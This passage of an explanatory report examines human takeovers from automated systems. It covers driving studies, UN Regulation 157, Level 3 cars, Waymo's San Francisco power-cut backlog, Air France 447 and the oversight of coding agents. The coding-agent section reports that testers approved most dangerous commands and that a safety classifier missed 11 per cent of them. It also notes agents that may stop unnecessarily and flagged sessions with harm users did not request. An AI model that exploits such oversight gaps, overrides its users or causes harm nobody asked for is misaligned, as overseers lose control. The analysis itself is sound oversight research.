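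Takeovers recorded in real cars appear faster than those in simulators, but the difference may have more to do with drivers' attention than with the road. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, with an overall average of 1.14 seconds and company averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. They take this as a sign that road and simulator results can differ substantially. But manufacturers normally test such cars with trained drivers whose job is to watch the road, so a customer watching a film should not be expected to take over as quickly.

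Shi studied ordinary people in a real car before Level 3 cars were on sale. She used a van with a second set of steering controls in the back, where a hidden driver played the part of the automation. Participants in the driver's seat believed the van was driving itself. They pressed a button to switch the system on and again to take over.

In the main experiment, 38 people travelled through a simulated traffic jam on a test track at up to 60 km/h. After the third and last takeover, the vehicle in front pulled aside at short distance to reveal an inflatable car standing in the lane. Most participants took over within 10 seconds, but five (13 per cent) took longer. With so few people, the true share could plausibly be from about 6 to 27 per cent. Their times may not be directly comparable with the simulator results, because pressing a button is more deliberate than turning a wheel. Still, these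 people were sober, had just received individual instruction and knew they were in a study.

Takeover times don't measure how well people handle the takeover. In video recordings, 46.4 per cent of participants with usable footage behaved poorly during or just after it. Some were still moving the seat back into its driving position or switching off the interior light once they had control. Others steered around the inflatable car without looking at the next lane. Drivers have some time to correct such mistakes at 60 km/h, but much less at 130 km/h, and Shi warns against applying her results to the higher speed.

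She also asked 39 people who had just experienced the same set-up on a German motorway what they would do in such a car. Five of them mentioned sleeping, which drivers may not do in a Level 3 car. Simulator averages do not include takeover times for people who have to wake up first.

### Which findings apply outside cars

The takeover time of 2.72 seconds is specific to driving. A driver is already in the seat, has usually had years of practice, can see the hazard on looking up, and needs only a hand or a foot to act. Someone who takes over from a coding agent may first have to read through its work, and a remote worker has to understand a driverless car's surroundings through cameras, so 2.72 seconds is almost certainly too optimistic for both. The strong effect of handheld devices also comes mainly from having to free the hands, so it should be smaller for a person who is already at a keyboard.

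Other findings concern people more than cars and probably do carry over to AI agents, although these experiments did not test that. People use more time when they have it, so a trial under pressure doesn't measure how long careful work takes. A person's first response, such as turning the wheel or clicking "approve", can come well before they understand the situation. Practice and expectation make people faster, so tests with frequent requests will underestimate response times for a system that rarely hands over control. An average that omits people who never responded will make any handover look faster than it is.

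The slowest responses matter less if the task can wait. A software agent can hold a payment for ten minutes until a reviewer responds, but a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres for every second its driver takes to resume control.

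## Evidence from cars, robotaxis and software agents in use

Level 3 cars are the clearest example of a handover built into a consumer product. They fall between Level 2 cars, whose drivers have to watch the road all the time, and Level 4 cars, which need no driver within their limits. Germany, Japan and other countries that apply United Nations vehicle rules approve Level 3 cars under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). The regulation covers motorway-type roads, which have a barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. It originally limited the cars to 60 km/h, but an amendment in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

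### How Regulation 157 arranges a handover

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The car has to give a visual signal along with a sound or vibration, and switch off any film or game on its own screens. It keeps driving in the meantime, and within four seconds it has to make the warning stronger. If the driver doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a stop, but it has to wait at least ten seconds from the start of the demand before it begins, unless it has a severe fault. It turns on its hazard lights, is meant to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, and stops in its lane or, if it can change lanes, somewhere safer such as the hard shoulder.

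Under this rule, the car can start its own stop no earlier than ten seconds after asking the driver to take over, but the warning a driver gets before a hazard depends on the kind of event. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) describes the rule more broadly, as a requirement to give drivers at least ten seconds for the transition.

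For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the takeover demand early enough to wait for the driver and still stop before it gets there if the driver doesn't respond. At 130 km/h, a car that waits ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 19 seconds and about 520 metres to stop. At 60 km/h, it needs 14 seconds and about 200 metres.

For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or a load falling from a truck, the car issues the demand as soon as it detects the problem, which may leave the driver less than ten seconds. A car approved for 130 km/h only has to detect objects up to 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in about 4 seconds at that speed. The regulation requires the car to be able to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, which takes roughly 150 metres. If a collision is imminent, the car brakes as hard as necessary or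 swerves, and it may delay giving up control until the danger has passed.

Most simulator experiments give a driver about seven seconds to deal with a blocked lane. A car that complies with Regulation 157 shouldn't leave the driver to deal with it, so the crash rates in those experiments come from a kind of handover the regulation is meant to prevent.

The car also has to check that somebody can take over. It issues a demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt. To detect a sleeping or unresponsive driver, it monitors signs such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls. At least two of these signs must have shown within the past 30 seconds that the driver is available. Otherwise the car gives a warning, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it has to issue a demand. A driver who fell asleep could therefore travel for about 45 seconds before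 the demand, and for at least 10 more before the car began to stop.

A driver absorbed in a film would pass these checks. The regulation is stricter at handover. If the driver only takes hold of the wheel, the car must confirm that the driver is attentive, for example looking at the road or the mirrors, before it gives up control. This fits driving experiments, which found that hands on the wheel are a poor sign of readiness.

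Each car must log its demands for the driver to take over and whether the cause was a planned or unplanned event, a system failure, a driver who was absent, unbelted or unavailable, or a driver who touched the brake, accelerator or indicator. These triggers are mostly fixed operating limits. A car may use learned software to recognise roadworks, but a rule that the manufacturer declared in advance then triggers the demand. The regulation does not require the car to estimate how much its next action matters, or whether this particular driver would do better.

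Those estimates matter less because the car can stop by itself. But the regulation also requires the car to recognise every situation that calls for a handover, and if it classifies one as ordinary traffic, it will not issue a demand.

### Level 3 cars on sale, withdrawn and on test

Hua and colleagues counted three companies that had brought Level 3 systems to market by August 2025.

| System | Launch | Maximum speed | If the driver does not respond |
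|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | Japan, 2021 | 50 km/h | Moves to the outermost lane or hard shoulder if possible, and stops |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | Germany, 2022; later California and Nevada | 60 km/h, later 95 km/h in Germany | Stops in its lane and calls the emergency services |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Germany, 2024 | 60 km/h | Stops in its lane |

The two German companies have since pulled back from Level 3 driving. Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* reported in January 2026 that Mercedes had withdrawn Drive Pilot for the time being. In February 2026, electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* reported that BMW would drop its system from the revised 7 Series that spring. BMW had charged €6,000 for it. In another model, the company charges €1,450 for a Level 2 system that works at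 up to 130 km/h but requires the driver to keep watching the road.

BMW gave limited customer benefit and low demand as its reasons, according to Heise's *Autonomous Driving*. S&P Global (2026) adds that regular deactivation disappointed customers. A system that works only up to 60 km/h has to hand over control at the end of every traffic jam. These handovers are predictable and fairly safe, but customers may not pay much for free time that ends whenever traffic starts moving. In the benefit formula, this is an inconvenience to the driver that a safety test would not measure.

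WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is developing a later Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). Stellantis, the owner of Fiat and Jeep, shelved its own Level 3 programme in 2025.

China, by contrast, granted its first conditional approvals for Level 3 cars in December 2025 and introduced mandatory safety standards in August 2026 (Global Times, *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows*, 2026). Officials were preparing a second batch of approvals in October. Volkswagen hopes to deliver its first Level 3 functions in the second half of 2027. The Chinese carmaker BYD announced in December 2026 that it had a permit to test Level 3 cars at up to 120 km/h (TechNode, *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h*, 2026). The permit covers only BYD's own test cars. Matta's *BYD gegen Mercedes* cites a BYD manager who expects a customer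 launch in about 2028.

There is very little public data on how well drivers took over in any of these cars. Hua and colleagues found no crashes involving Level 3 systems in US public reports up to 13 June 2025. But BMW's system was never on sale there, and Mercedes offered its system in only two states, at up to 40 mph. The crash count also means little without the distance driven. If customers had driven 100,000 miles with the system on, zero crashes would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 30 per million miles.

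### The San Francisco power cut

A robotaxi has no driver on board, so it contacts a remote worker when it needs help. It usually sends a question and keeps control of the driving, as in the Austin school bus case. During the power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many cars sent requests at once.

A fire at a substation cut off power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Some Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights on and did not cross. Others stopped in the middle of junctions, forcing drivers to swerve around them. City officials asked residents to stay off the roads. Waymo suspended its service, had its cars park at the roadside, and returned them to their depots in waves.

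Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The confirmation requests that caused the backlog came from a precaution that Waymo introduced during its early deployment and that had worked in smaller power cuts.

Waymo did not say how many requests its staff received, how many people were on duty or how long the cars waited. A rough calculation suggests that the timing of the requests mattered more than their total. If each of the 7,000 crossings had taken one minute of staff time, the work would have totalled 117 hours. About 70 people, the number Waymo said it had on duty in February 2026, could do that in 100 minutes if the requests arrived at a steady rate, but a power cut affects many cars at once.

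Waymo responded by changing when its cars ask for help. It began giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. A single car at a dark signal can't tell whether one set of lights has failed or a third of the city has lost power. Sharing outage information can resolve this uncertainty for every car at once, whereas extra staff would have to resolve it one car at a time.

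Asking workers for confirmation less often is an improvement only if their answers rarely changed what the cars did. If workers sometimes stopped a car from pulling out in front of another vehicle, the change removed a useful check. The 7,000 crossings don't show how often workers did this, because Waymo did not separate those a worker had confirmed from the rest.

### What coding agents ask, and what people approve

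Software agents produce far more records of this kind. Anthropic examined half a million sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, to study agent autonomy. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The table gives the most common reasons for each kind of stop, as classified by Anthropic's own model.

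| Why the agent stopped | Share (%) | Why the user interrupted | Share (%) |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35 | To supply missing context or corrections | 32 |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21 | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17 |
| To clarify a vague request | 13 | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7 |
| To request passwords or access | 12 | The user wanted to do the next step | 7 |
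| To get approval before acting | 11 | The user changed the requirements | 5 |

In at least 60 per cent of its stops, the agent needed a preference, a clearer request or access that only the user could provide. The user can help a lot in those cases without being a better programmer than the agent. A car's takeover requests are different, because a driver who takes over has to drive well.

Anthropic warns that the agent may still be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. Experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages). If about a third of those interruptions supplied context or corrections, as in the whole sample, users supplied something the agent might have asked for in roughly 3 per cent of turns. This rough check on when the agent stops leaves out any mistakes that users didn't notice.

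Users also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5 to 9 per cent of turns. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

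Later figures cast doubt on whether approving each step was much of a safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which promotes one of the company's own features, reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. But users treated plans differently, perhaps because a plan offers a real choice and appears less often.

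A controlled test gives stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This pattern resembles the decline in attention found in laboratory studies of rare events. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users.

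Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a classifier, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Simon Willison, a software developer, accepts that this is better than constant approval but notes that the remaining 11 per cent would have gone through. The testers had caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so requiring human approval as well would have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

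These results don't include a false-alarm rate on harmless commands, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. At one customer, the software company Gusto, about 10 per cent of sessions had a block. Anthropic also compared real sessions flagged by its safety system and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users could choose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

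Even in auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress. This handover comes after something has repeatedly gone wrong, and the user may not have followed the work for an hour.

### Air France 447

A sudden handover of this kind contributed to the crash of Air France flight 447 in the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Searchers recovered the flight recorders two years later, and the French accident investigator, the BEA, published its final report in July 2012.

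The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet. The captain had left to rest a few minutes earlier, with two co-pilots in charge. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and their readings no longer matched. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 Universal Time, followed by the system that automatically controlled engine thrust. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which is a loss of lift that occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle.

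One co-pilot said almost at once that he had the controls, but while correcting a roll to the right, he also pulled the nose up much too far. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. Less than 50 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began and sounded for almost a minute, while he mostly kept pulling back. His takeover was still excellent by the usual measure in driving experiments, which is how quickly a person responds.

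The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. Soon afterwards the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still up. To recover, the crew had to push the nose down and hold it there, but the BEA concluded that they never understood that the aircraft had stalled. The recordings end 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

The faulty speed readings lasted only about a minute. If the crew had kept the nose angle and thrust close to their cruise settings during that time, the aircraft would probably have flown on. The BEA found that surprise played a large part in the crew's first reactions and in their failure to understand the situation. Neither co-pilot had trained for unreliable airspeed and manual flying at high altitude. Bainbridge had warned about this loss of practice in 1983.

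The stall warning made matters worse because the computers treated the measurements it relied on as invalid when the recorded speed was below 60 knots. The warning therefore stopped when the aircraft was deep in the stall, and it sounded again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose and the speed readings recovered.

The autopilot followed its rule, since it could not fly normally without reliable speed readings. But the crew had no lead time, and no automatic fallback held the aircraft steady while they worked out what had happened. Regulation 157 requires a car to keep driving during the transition and to aim for a safe transfer of control even after a severe fault.

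### Misses that leave no record

The BEA could reconstruct this handover because the autopilot disconnected at a recorded moment. A handover that was needed but never happened leaves no such entry. Suppose a Level 3 car fails to detect debris and the driver looks up in time to steer round it. Regulation 157 requires the car to record that the driver overrode the steering, but the same entry would appear if the driver had just felt like driving. The log may show a collision if the car hits the debris, but it shows nothing if the car misses it by luck.

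Records of a system's requests for human help can show how many were useful, but not how often the system should have asked and didn't. If reviewers judge 60 of 100 requests to have been necessary, the system may have caught 92 per cent of the moments that needed a person, if it missed 5, or only 11 per cent, if it missed 500.

As in the Austin case, the records also don't show what would have happened without the handover. For Air France 447, some comparison is possible because other Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings in a similar way and flown on safely. Any estimate of how often such handovers fail would have to include those flights, because the accident report alone would make failure look almost certain.
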